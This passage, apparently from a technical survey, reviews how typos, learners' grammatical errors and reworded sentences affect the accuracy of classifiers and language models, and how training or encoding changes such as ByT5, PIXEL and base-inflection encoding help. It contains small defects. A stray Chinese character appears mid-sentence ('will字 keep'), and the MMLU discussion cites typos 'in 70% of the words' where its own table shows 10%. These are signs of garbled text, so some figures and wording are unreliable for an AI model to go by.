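A model can also take the bytes that encode each character as input instead of subwords. A typo then changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word as it was. *ByT5* (2021) introduced such a model and compared it with mT5, a subword model with the same number of parameters (1.23 billion). Both were fine-tuned only on English and tested on NLI in many languages.

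One experiment added five kinds of noise to the test texts only, and a second added the same noise to the training texts too. Training on noise can therefore be compared directly with changing the encoding. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of noise removed. Accuracy on clean text was 81.1% for mT5 and 79.7% for ByT5.

| Noise | mT5 | mT5 trained on the noise | ByT5 | ByT5 trained on the noise |
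|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 18.3 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 25.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 34.4 | 32.0 | 24.4 | 8.7 |

For dropped characters, the noise closest to ordinary typos, training works about as well as switching to a byte-level model. mT5 scores 70.9% after training on the noise, and ByT5 scores 68.3% without it. Training ByT5 on the noise as well raises its score to 71.5%, barely more than the trained mT5. Training closes 44% of mT5's gap, far more than the 3% in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment. The difference is that the characters here were dropped at random, while their attacker searched for the worst edit.

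The choice of encoding matters much more for capitals. A subword tokeniser may split "ORDER" and "oRdEr" into entirely different pieces from "order", and mT5 did worse on random capitals after training on them than before. The 7-point advantage of bytes in the table was measured with 10% of characters dropped, which damages about four in ten five-letter words, so the advantage is probably smaller on lightly misspelt text.

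The main drawback of byte-level models is that they are slower, because a sentence has several times as many bytes as subwords. ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at labelling this dataset, depending on model size. Its developers note that classifying sentence pairs is close to a worst case for its speed.

### Pictures of text

Pixel-based models treat text as an image. A program draws the sentence and cuts the picture into small patches, and the network learns about language by filling in hidden patches. A typo changes a few patches and leaves the others nearly unchanged. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT, which learned from broadly similar English texts. They fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean examples, then added typos with MulTypo, the generator that imitates real typing. The table shows accuracy in percent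 by the share of words with typos.

| Task and model | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 92.3 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| SST-2, PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 93.9 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| MNLI, BERT | 76.2 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| MNLI, PIXEL | 62.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 83.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

PIXEL lost far less accuracy than BERT. At the heaviest noise on MNLI, PIXEL lost 15% and BERT lost 42%, even counting only accuracy above the 33% expected from guessing. BERT may have lost more partly because typos lengthen its input. With typos in 40% of the words, BERT's tokeniser produced nearly 30% more pieces, while the number of PIXEL's patches hardly changed.

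Tang and colleagues found that PIXEL, a pixel-based model, outperformed BERT on SST-2 when 40% of the words had typos. They conclude that pixel-based models can outperform text-based ones under heavy noise, but the result is narrow. PIXEL never overtook BERT on MNLI, and RoBERTa, a subword model with BERT's basic design and more pretraining, beat PIXEL at every noise level on both tasks. Of these three models, RoBERTa is the best choice for misspelt English.

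PIXEL is also hard to fine-tune. On MNLI, a small increase in the learning rate (the size of each training step) cut the number of successful runs from nine in ten to none, while BERT succeeded every time. On SST-2, two of ten PIXEL runs stuck at about 68% accuracy on the development set, even though all ten fitted the training data almost perfectly.

### What tokenisers alone can do

ByT5 and PIXEL differ from the models they were compared with in more than how they encode text. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of the other differences with their 14 models, and their results are less favourable to bytes. On English questions with spelling and grammar errors, the model with ByT5's tokeniser lost 4% of its accuracy, the least of any model, compared with an average of 11%. But on a wider mix of English noise, including typos, stray spaces and look-alike letters, it lost 14%, close to the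 average of 15%.

The best tokeniser across all categories was TokenMonster, whose 32,000 subwords come from English text only. Its model's accuracy fell by 17% on average, compared with 24% across the 14 models and 22% for bytes. Many tokenisers use different tokens for "hello" at the start of a text and "hello" after a space, but TokenMonster uses the same token for both. It also looks ahead before choosing a split. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result, which fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding that a classifier is safer when variants of a word produce fewer distinct inputs. The evidence is tentative because the general English test uses 40 simple questions in several altered versions, the tokenisers differ in many ways at once, and TokenMonster's model was less accurate on clean text. Base-inflection encoding applies the same principle to grammar by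 separating a word's ending from its base form.

### Do artificial typos prepare a model for real ones?

Most training on typos uses artificial ones, because real misspellings with known corrections are scarce. The best evidence on whether this works comes from machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and learners' essays. They replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, which altered 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

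For French, real misspellings lowered the score of a system that builds words from characters from 42.5 to 17.4. Training on both scrambled words and keyboard slips raised the score on real misspellings only to 18.7, closing 5% of the gap. Training on real misspellings raised it to 36.0, closing 74%, but lowered the score on clean text to 28.8. Training on a mix of all three was a better compromise, scoring 31.8 on real misspellings and 37.0 on clean text.

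Training on real misspellings worked partly because Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same lists. The lists had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the system had already seen many of the test errors. The failure of training on artificial misspellings is more informative. To find the cause, the researchers examined about 40 real German errors. Of these, 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, but their artificial noise contained neither type of error.

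A spell checker was at best a partial fix. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelt texts through Google's checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and passed the result to Google Translate. This closed 18% of the gap in translation quality between clean and misspelt text for French and 32% for German, but made Czech slightly worse. Czech words have many endings, and the checker often offered a long list of candidates.

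*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) showed that training on artificial typos can help with real ones if the mixture includes the right kinds. The researchers left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each of the rest a random character deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, with new typos each time a sentence was repeated. They used no real misspellings in training. At the heaviest noise, this closed 50% of the gap for German, 28% for French and 21% for Czech, and changed clean scores by less than one point. For German, leaving deletions out of the mixture eliminated most of the gain, while leaving out swaps made almost no difference.

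The benefit of training on typos depends on how common they are. Training on artificial typos gained 3.4 BLEU points when 10% of the German words had real misspellings. It gained only 0.2 when 2.4% of the words did, less than the 0.7 points it lost on clean text. It had no clear effect on Reddit posts, which differ from edited text more in slang, new words and grammar than in spelling.

These are translation systems, and a classifier that needs only the gist of a text may gain less because errors harm it less. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) compared training on noise with correcting the text first, for both kinds of task. Its artificial errors were based on teacher-corrected writing, in which native English students made errors of all kinds in 4.7% of words and learners in 6.6% to 11.7%. The paper recommends training on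 noise for large models with plenty of data, such as translation systems, and correction for classification tasks with limited data. Its main example of such a classification task is labelling the grammatical role of each word, where a misspelling directly obscures the word being labelled, so the advice is less certain for classifiers that label whole texts.

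## How much do learners' grammatical mistakes matter, and can training fix it?

Random grammatical mistakes lower the accuracy of the encoder models discussed below by a few points. Accuracy falls far more when a search selects mistakes to make the model fail, but training can recover most of that loss, at least for wrong word endings.

Methods built for typos do little to help with learners' grammatical mistakes. A spelling corrector would miss the error in "The waiters always brings the wrong order" because every word is spelt correctly.

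### Eight mistakes from student essays

*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* is the fullest study. Yin, Long and colleagues copied mistakes from essays by students at the National University of Singapore, using a collection of about 59,800 sentences that pairs each faulty one with its correction. They picked eight common types of error and listed which words can replace which. For articles, prepositions and linking words, the probability of each replacement depends on how often the students made that mistake. For word choice, the replacement is picked at random from ten dictionary synonyms.

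The table applies each type to an invented complaint, "The waiters always bring the wrong order to our table, and we will never return." The last two columns give each type's share of the edits in successful greedy attacks on BERT.

| Type of error | Example | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | always *convey* the wrong order | 43% | 50% |
| Subject-verb agreement | the waiters always *brings* | 21% | 18% |
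| Article | bring wrong order | 10% | 4% |
| Verb form | the waiters always *bringing* | 9% | 6% |
| Preposition | *in* our table | 7% | 8% |
| Noun number | the wrong *orders* | 5% | 3% |
| Linking word | *but* we will never return | 3% | 5% |
| Word order | we *never will* return | 2% | 6% |

The researchers inserted these errors into four classification tasks: SST-2, MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MRPC (whether two news sentences mean the same thing). In tasks with pairs of texts, they altered only one text. They either drew errors at random, matching the students' mix of error types, or searched for the most harmful ones, changing at most 15% of the words. They used a greedy search, a beam search that keeps the five best partial versions instead of one, and, on the smaller datasets, a genetic algorithm.

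They tested BERT, RoBERTa and two older encoders, InferSent and ELMo. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | SST-2, random | SST-2, greedy | SST-2, genetic | MNLI, random | MNLI, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 5.8 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 8.3 | 36.5 |
| ELMo | 4.6 | 37.6 | 59.3 | 7.8 | 29.6 |
| BERT | 4.7 | 33.5 | 58.5 | 6.6 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 3.5 | 31.1 | 56.4 | 5.7 | 20.7 |

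Across all four tasks, random errors flipped between 2% and 10% of the correct answers. Errors chosen by search flipped an average of 39%, according to the detailed results. The published average for these is 29%, but this seems to be a mistake, because the detailed results give that figure only if the random tests are included.

RoBERTa was the most robust model, and the researchers suggest this may be because it was pretrained on more text (160 gigabytes, against BERT's 16). Its lead over BERT on SST-2 was small. Among the reviews that RoBERTa, BERT and ELMo all classified correctly, the greedy search made RoBERTa misclassify 28.2% and BERT 30.0%.

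### What 3.5%, 31% and 56% mean for real users

RoBERTa's three results on SST-2 come from the same film reviews and the same eight types of error, but they answer different questions.

The random result, 3.5%, is the closest to what learners would experience, but it is probably too high, because the program changed 14% of the words and the students made mistakes in only about 6%. If the harm is proportional to the number of errors, the students' rate would flip about 1.5% of RoBERTa's correct answers. Yin and colleagues' results give that assumption some support, since the success of their greedy search on MNLI rose almost linearly with the number of changed words. The estimate covers only these eight types of mistake, and beginners make more mistakes than university students.

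The greedy search found a set of plausible mistakes that changed RoBERTa's answer for 31% of reviews, but a learner would have to make those particular mistakes by accident. The 31% also includes some invalid examples, since annotators in the label check described earlier kept the original label for only 88% of the altered reviews.

The genetic search succeeded on 56% of the reviews while changing about the same share of words as the greedy search (8.4% against 8.2%), so the greedy search misses many harmful combinations of changes. Beam search succeeded on 31.9%, little better than the greedy search, perhaps because both go through the words in the same fixed order. Nobody checked the labels of the genetic search's examples, so 56% is the least certain of the three success rates.

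### Which mistakes do the damage

Word choice accounts for about half of the harmful edits on SST-2, but these edits are hardly grammatical mistakes. They replace a word with a dictionary synonym, which Chiang and Lee criticised as a kind of attack because the synonym usually belongs to a different sense of the word. One altered news sentence in Yin and colleagues' paper has "liken with" where the original had "compared with". The counts also depend partly on how many options the search has for each word, which is ten for word choice and one for agreement.

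Agreement errors are more surprising, because adding or dropping an -s on a present-tense verb rarely changes the meaning, yet these errors made up about a fifth of the harmful edits. Errors in noun endings alter words in much the same way but did far less harm.

BERT's layers carry information about agreement errors. The researchers froze the layers and trained a small classifier on top to tell correct sentences from sentences with one or two errors. With the best layer, the classifier was right 95% of the time for agreement errors and 74% for word order errors, the hardest type to detect. With only BERT's input vectors, before any layer has combined information from different words, it was right 70% of the time for agreement errors.

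An error also affects BERT's predictions of the words around it. When the researchers changed "this group of people" to "these group of people" and hid the word "group", the probability BERT gave to "group" fell by 0.41, while the probabilities of the other nearby words fell by less than 0.1. Accuracy plausibly falls because BERT's layers encode the mistake and represent the neighbouring words differently, and ordinary fine-tuning on copy-edited text never teaches the classifier to ignore the difference.

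### A search over word endings

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, focused on inflection, which many second-language speakers use inconsistently. Their program, Morpheus, goes through a sentence from left to right. At each noun, verb or adjective, it tries every other form with the same part of speech and keeps the one that raises the model's loss most. It stops as soon as the model fails. If it reaches the end without success, it tries again from right to left. Most words have fewer than five forms, so the search is small enough that Morpheus, unlike TextFooler, does not need to rank the words first. In the restaurant complaint, it might produce "The waiter always bringing the wrong orders".

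The paper's tests are on question answering and translation, not classification. In one test, BERT had to find the answer to a question in a passage or reply that there was none. Its score on answerable questions fell from 81.2 to 74.1 when every eligible word got a random ending, and to 57.5 with Morpheus. For example, BERT replied that the passage had no answer to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", although it had answered the grammatical version.

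That question doesn't look much like a real learner's. For each of the two tasks, Tan and colleagues had three paid online workers rate 130 altered sentences that had badly damaged the model's output. The workers judged who could have written each sentence (a native speaker, a second-language speaker, a beginner or no human) and how likely it was to mean the same as the original.

| Judgment | General workers, questions | US native speakers, questions | General workers, translation | US native speakers, translation |
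|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human could have written it | 94% | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Same meaning at least "somewhat likely" | 93% | 84% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's figure of about 95% plausible sentences relies on the more lenient group of workers. Tan and colleagues suggest that workers who speak English as a second language may be more forgiving. Changing "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible sentences. The question was also easy to pass, because a sentence that some human could have written may still be one that almost nobody would write. The researchers acknowledge that Morpheus finds word endings that mislead a model rather than those that learners get wrong.

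### Training on wrong endings

Running Morpheus on every training text would take too long, so the team used a shortcut that they call adversarial fine-tuning.

1. Run Morpheus on the development or test set and count how often each kind of ending, such as a plural noun or an -ing form, appears in the successful attacks.
2. Make four altered copies of every training text, giving each noun, verb and adjective a random ending. Draw the endings in proportion to those counts.
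3. Add the copies to the original texts and train the finished model for one more epoch.

This training is closer to random augmentation than to the min-max objective described earlier, because it runs no search on the training texts. The attack only determines which endings are common.

Adversarial fine-tuning worked well on question answering. For SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, Morpheus lowered the score over all questions from 87.7 to 73.3. After four epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, a new Morpheus search lowered the score only to 84.7, which closes 79% of the gap. The trained model scored 87.1 on clean questions. It scored 85.9 on the attacks saved from the original model, so those attacks overstated its robustness only slightly.

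The evidence on all eight types of error is weaker. Yin and colleagues added greedy attacks to BERT's training data for MRPC, and its accuracy on altered test pairs rose from 46% to 82%, closing about nine-tenths of the gap with clean text. Accuracy on clean text barely changed. However, they describe testing on a fixed altered development set, without searching for new attacks on the retrained model, and the A2T experiments showed that such tests can be misleading.

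### Training compared with a different encoding

*Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), a second paper by much the same team, has the best comparison for classification. It compares adversarial fine-tuning with base-inflection encoding, which changes the input instead of the training data. A program labels each word's part of speech and splits every inflected noun, verb and adjective into its base form and a symbol for the ending. For example, "The waiters always brings the wrong order" becomes "The waiter [plural] always bring [third person singular] the wrong order". BERT's usual tokeniser then processes the result.

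The agreement error therefore changes one symbol and leaves "bring" intact. The encoding also represents "took", "taking" and "taken" with the shared symbol "take", whereas they can be three unrelated pieces in BERT's ordinary tokeniser.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on MNLI, in percent, on clean text and under a Morpheus attack, along with the share of the gap closed. Matched test pairs come from the same kinds of source as the training pairs, and mismatched pairs come from other kinds.

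| Model | Matched | Gap closed | Mismatched | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.4 → 58.7 | | 83.6 → 59.8 | |
| With adversarial fine-tuning | 83.9 → 83.9 | 102% | 83.9 → 75.8 | 67% |
| With the encoding | 83.0 → 76.1 | 70% | 83.5 → 76.6 | 71% |
| With the encoding and one more clean epoch | 82.2 → 81.1 | 90% | 83.4 → 81.0 | 89% |
| With the encoding, endings hidden | 82.3 → 80.2 | 87% | 83.2 → 81.2 | 90% |

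Adversarial fine-tuning closed the whole gap on text from the same genres as the training data (matched) and two-thirds of it on text from other genres (mismatched). Tan and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning works less well on unfamiliar kinds of writing, and that the encoding does not have this weakness.

The first of those results is hard to believe. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 83.86% on clean text and 83.87% under attack. A search that only keeps harmful changes should not raise accuracy. It would also be surprising if the search failed on every one of nearly 10,000 pairs, since it lowered the same model's accuracy by 8 points on the mismatched set. Reused attacks from the original model, or an error in the table, would explain the number more easily than perfect robustness. One question-answering score in the paper also rises under attack, from 68.85 to 70.68. The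 67% is the safer estimate of what adversarial fine-tuning achieves, and it leaves little evidence for a difference between familiar and unfamiliar text.

The encoding closed 70% of the gap without any training on wrong endings. An extra epoch on clean text raised this to about 90%, probably because the new symbols were absent from BERT's pretraining and the model takes further training to adapt to them. That version lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy on matched text and 0.2 on mismatched text. The robust encodings for typos lost far more clean accuracy on MNLI because they merged words with different meanings, whereas the forms of one verb share a meaning.

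The last row of the table comes from a test that replaced every ending with the same dummy symbol, which showed the model that a word was inflected but not how. Accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 5 points compared with the full encoding, and clean accuracy fell by less than one. MNLI apparently requires very little information from word endings, so robustness to changes in them is easy to achieve there. But a classifier that ignores endings will字 keep the same prediction when a change of ending should alter it, for example when a hypothesis differs from its premise only in tense. In translation, where the output needs the right tense and number, hiding the endings lowered the score on clean text by 1.5 BLEU points.

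Neither method specifically addresses missing articles, wrong prepositions or odd word choices. Noun number, agreement and verb form made up about a third of the harmful edits in Yin and colleagues' attacks on BERT with MNLI. The encoding also depends on a part-of-speech tagger, which learners' English can confuse. In "it could turns out even better", the tagger labelled "turns" as an uninflected noun, so the encoding left it whole.

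The choice between the two methods matters much less for ordinary users than the table suggests. Random errors of all eight types, at more than twice the students' error rate, flipped 6.6% of BERT's correct answers on MNLI. Scaled down to the students' rate as before, that is about 3%, and perhaps a third of those flips come from wrong word endings, so either method could recover about one point. The encoding with an extra epoch loses about that much accuracy on clean matched text, whereas adversarial fine-tuning raised clean accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice unless someone is deliberately searching for endings that make the classifier fail.

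### Second-language English and prompted models

The evidence on training comes from 2020 encoders. Newer studies test how well prompted LLMs perform on second-language English, but don't train them on it.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) tested four LLMs on texts rewritten to resemble beginners' English, with or without typos from MulTypo. Two of their six benchmarks are close to classification, because the model picks one of several given answers. These are MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and the other three benchmarks test free writing. None of the six has one fixed set of labels, as classification in the strict sense does.

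The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent. The figures for second-language English are averages over eight first languages.

| Model | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Second-language English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.2 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 69.2 | 58.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

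Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects of typos and second-language English overlap, so the two together lower scores by less than the sum of their separate effects. On MMLU, they put the overlap at about 11 points for both ChatGPT-5.2 and LLaMA. ChatGPT's scores do not support that figure. With typos in 70% of the words, it lost 4.9 points from typos alone, 15.3 from second-language English alone and 19.7 from both, which is nearly the sum of the separate losses. LLaMA's overlap depends on a clean score that is identical to Qwen's and 10.5 points above LLaMA's own score with light typos. No other model lost more than 2 points from light typos, so that clean score may be an error. In the remaining two models, the overlap is about a point or less.

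Much of the 15-point loss probably comes from the rewriting rather than from learners' grammar. The rewriting tool comes from *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). An LLM first replaces advanced words with simpler ones, then removes grammar above the learner's level and adds mistakes typical of the learner's first language. A second LLM checks after each change that the meaning is the same. Human reviewers looked at 200 changes that this checker had accepted and found that about one in six had altered the meaning. A typical text goes through more than one change.

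The scores of different models also suggest that the rewriting damaged the questions. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLMs on GSM8K. Six of them scored between 74.9% and 76.7% on the beginner versions, although their scores on the original questions ranged from 91.1% to 96.4%. Such similar scores would be expected if about a fifth of the problems no longer had the same answer. If the grammar were only harder to follow, the stronger models should have scored higher. In one example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". On WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two possible answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

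In *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, models were about as accurate on text by real second-language speakers as on text by native speakers, at least on classification tasks with an objectively correct answer. The study's 124 participants were shown a task and the correct answer, and wrote text that should lead a model to that answer, producing 12,519 texts across all tasks. On the classification tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right on 94% of the native speakers' texts and 93% of the others. The gap was no more than about a point for any of the other four models, all from 2024 or earlier.

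On the one subjective task, rating food reviews, the models did better with non-native writers. GPT-4o scored 84% on their reviews and 77% on those by native speakers, which it more often rated too positively. Grammar is unlikely to be the cause. Most of the non-native writers were advanced, and Reusens and colleagues removed texts that showed a misunderstanding of the task, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. It does suggest that fluent second-language English lowers a classifier's score by about a point.

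Telling a model that the writers were non-native speakers lowered its accuracy more than their writing did. When the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet was correctly told this, its accuracy on the study's objective tasks fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, September 2026) tried to separate grammar from the other things that make a text less fluent. They had an LLM translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill in each of five areas, including content, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models. All the tasks involve writing or translating text, not classification.

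Raising a request by one level in one area of writing, such as grammar or content, improved the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, according to an LLM judge whose scores agreed only moderately with people's. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than grammar and vocabulary. Poor content can leave out information that the model needs, which a wrong verb ending usually does not. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

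## What happens when a sentence is rearranged but its meaning stays the same?

Rearranging a sentence usually leaves a recent model's answer unchanged. In the broadest test, from 2026, language models lost less than 2 points of accuracy on exam questions when only the structure changed. Older studies report much higher failure rates, partly because they try several rewordings of each sentence and count a failure if any one of them misleads the classifier.

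### Paraphrases made to order

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a paraphrase generator that rewords a sentence to fit a structure the user requests.

1. Collect more than 50 million pairs of English sentences with similar meanings. One sentence in each pair is an original, and the other is a machine translation of its Czech counterpart.
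2. Parse both sentences, which gives each a tree of clauses and phrases.
3. Train a network to write the second sentence, given the first sentence and the second one's tree.
4. Train another network to work out a full tree from a template, which is just the top two levels of a tree. Users then only need to supply a template.

The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Given the input "The waiters always bring the wrong order to our table" and a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, the system might produce "To our table, the waiters always bring the wrong order."

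Only 51.6% of the system's paraphrases exactly matched the requested template. Human raters judged 62% of a sample to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% to be ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18% to differ in meaning from the original.

### At least one of ten

Iyyer and colleagues used these paraphrases to test two LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and were common before BERT. One classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST, the source of SST-2. The other did NLI on SICK, a set of short, simple sentence pairs, and for this test they reworded only the first sentence of each pair. They picked ten common templates at random and generated a paraphrase with each. They called an example "broken" if the classifier got the original right and at least one of the ten paraphrases wrong.

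They then added paraphrases of the training texts to the training set and retrained the classifiers. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary back-translation, which changes words more than structure. The table shows percentages before and after this training.

| | SST | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by controlled paraphrases | 41.8 → 31.4 | 33.8 → 19.8 |
| Clean accuracy, trained on controlled paraphrases | 83.1 → 83.0 | 82.1 → 82.7 |
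| Broken by back-translation | 20.2 → 20.0 | 20.4 → 11.2 |
| Clean accuracy, trained on back-translation | 83.1 → 82.3 | 82.1 → 82.0 |

Each review had ten chances to fail, so 41.8% is not the failure rate for a single paraphrase. If failures were independent, a 5.3% failure rate per paraphrase would be enough to produce that figure. Failures probably cluster in reviews that are difficult for the classifier, so the rate per paraphrase is likely to be higher than 5.3%, but it could still be far below 41.8%.

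Training on paraphrases reduced the number of broken examples by a quarter on SST and two-fifths on SICK, with no real loss of clean accuracy. However, Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates in training and testing, and they point out that this shows robustness only to those templates. Paraphrase training transfers only weakly to other kinds of variation.

### When the paraphrase changes the label

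Some of the broken examples came from faulty paraphrases rather than classifier errors, such as one that dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from a review. Iyyer and colleagues had three workers label each of 100 broken examples per task, and the workers chose the original label about 77% of the time. Counting only that share lowers the broken rates to about 32% on SST and 26% on SICK. This correction may be too large, because people also disagree with some labels of unaltered text (11% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study).

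Invalid paraphrases make the benefit of training harder to judge. On SST, they account for about 9.6 of the 41.8 points, and training lowered the total by 10.4 points. If all of that improvement was on valid paraphrases, training fixed about a third of the real failures. If the classifier mainly learned to keep its original predictions on invalid paraphrases, training fixed almost none. The second possibility is a concern because the training set also contained faulty paraphrases with the original labels, which teach a classifier to keep its prediction even when the meaning changes. On SICK, the same calculation shows that training fixed between 25% and 53% of the real failures, so it helped in either case.

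Two later studies each trained classifiers on paraphrases from a new generator and attacked them with Iyyer and colleagues' system. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (2021) introduced the generator SynPG. Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, built AMRPG, which also receives a graph of who did what to whom. Both tested classifiers about as accurate as BERT on SST-2, the sentence-matching task MRPC, and RTE (a two-way version of NLI). The attack had up to five attempts at each text. The table shows percentages before and after training on the new paraphrases.

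| Task | Broken, SynPG | Clean accuracy, SynPG | Broken, AMRPG | Clean accuracy, AMRPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 46.7 → 39.6 | 91.9 → 88.9 | 38.8 → 36.7 | 92.2 → 91.6 |
| MRPC | 52.8 → 35.5 | 84.1 → 80.1 | 52.9 → 38.3 | 83.3 → 80.6 |
| RTE | 58.3 → 33.9 | 63.2 → 60.7 | 58.1 → 39.3 | 62.1 → 58.8 |

Training helped much less on SST-2 than on the other two tasks, and clean accuracy fell every time. The RTE results are the least informative because those classifiers were not much better than guessing even on clean text.

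Bad paraphrases in the training data are one likely reason for the loss of clean accuracy. Human raters judged that 24% of SynPG's outputs were not paraphrases. When Huang and colleagues used it to make "The dog chased the cat on the street" passive, it produced "The dog was chased by the cat on the street". Reversing the roles like this rarely affects sentiment, but it can change the correct label on MRPC or RTE. AMRPG got that sentence right, yet training on its paraphrases also lowered clean accuracy, so reversed roles can't be the whole explanation.

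### One rewording at a time

A test that uses one checked paraphrase per text is closer to what ordinary users would experience. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test, built from 1,126 reworded RTE pairs. Crowd workers approved the paraphrases, and the researchers then removed the 4% of pairs in which the rewording could have changed the correct label. The paraphrases change vocabulary as well as structure.

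| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, reworded (%) | Labels that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

Accuracy barely changed because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones, which suggests that many of the changes occurred on low-confidence pairs. The 5.5% is an attack success rate for a single paraphrase chosen without reference to the model.

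People reword more freely than programs do. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 inference problems with two possible answers. One type of problem asks whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely, and another asks which of two explanations is more plausible. If a model is right on a share $\theta$ of a problem's paraphrases, the chance that it is right on both or wrong on both of two random ones is $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$. The average over all problems is the model's consistency:

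$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right]$$

RoBERTa's consistency was between 86% and 92% on the four datasets, so rewording a problem had an 8% to 14% chance of changing whether RoBERTa answered it correctly. On the dataset where it was 84.6% accurate and 90.1% consistent, Srikanth and colleagues' formula attributes about 38% of the variance in its correctness to wording and the rest to differences between problems.

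RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-made ones in three of the four datasets, so tests with generated paraphrases may be too easy. But the human paraphrases could also add small details, so they didn't test wording alone. High consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. An LSTM was 100% consistent on one dataset but got only 51.6% of the answers right, about what it would score by always picking the same option.

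The same pattern appears in language models on tasks other than classification. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026) gave 13 models reworded factual questions and mathematical problems. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. GPT-3.5's most common answer across wordings differed from its answer to the original wording for 12.7% of GSM8K problems. Yet scoring the most common answers instead raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

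### Is it the structure or the words?

Most paraphrases change structure and vocabulary together. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (February 2026) changed them separately to test 23 language models. For the structural changes, a parser found the subject, verb and objects of each sentence, and a set of rules determined which of eight rearrangements were possible. These included switching between active and passive, moving a question word, and turning "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". Llama-3.3-70B then carried out one of them. For the vocabulary changes, the same model replaced words with synonyms.

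The three benchmarks test more than classification. MMLU is the closest to it because the model chooses among four possible answers to each exam question. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and in AMEGA it writes free-text answers to clinical questions.

| Benchmark | Average loss, structure | Average loss, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, points) | 1.64 | 7.72 |
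| SQuAD (F1, points) | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 0.54 | 1.25 |

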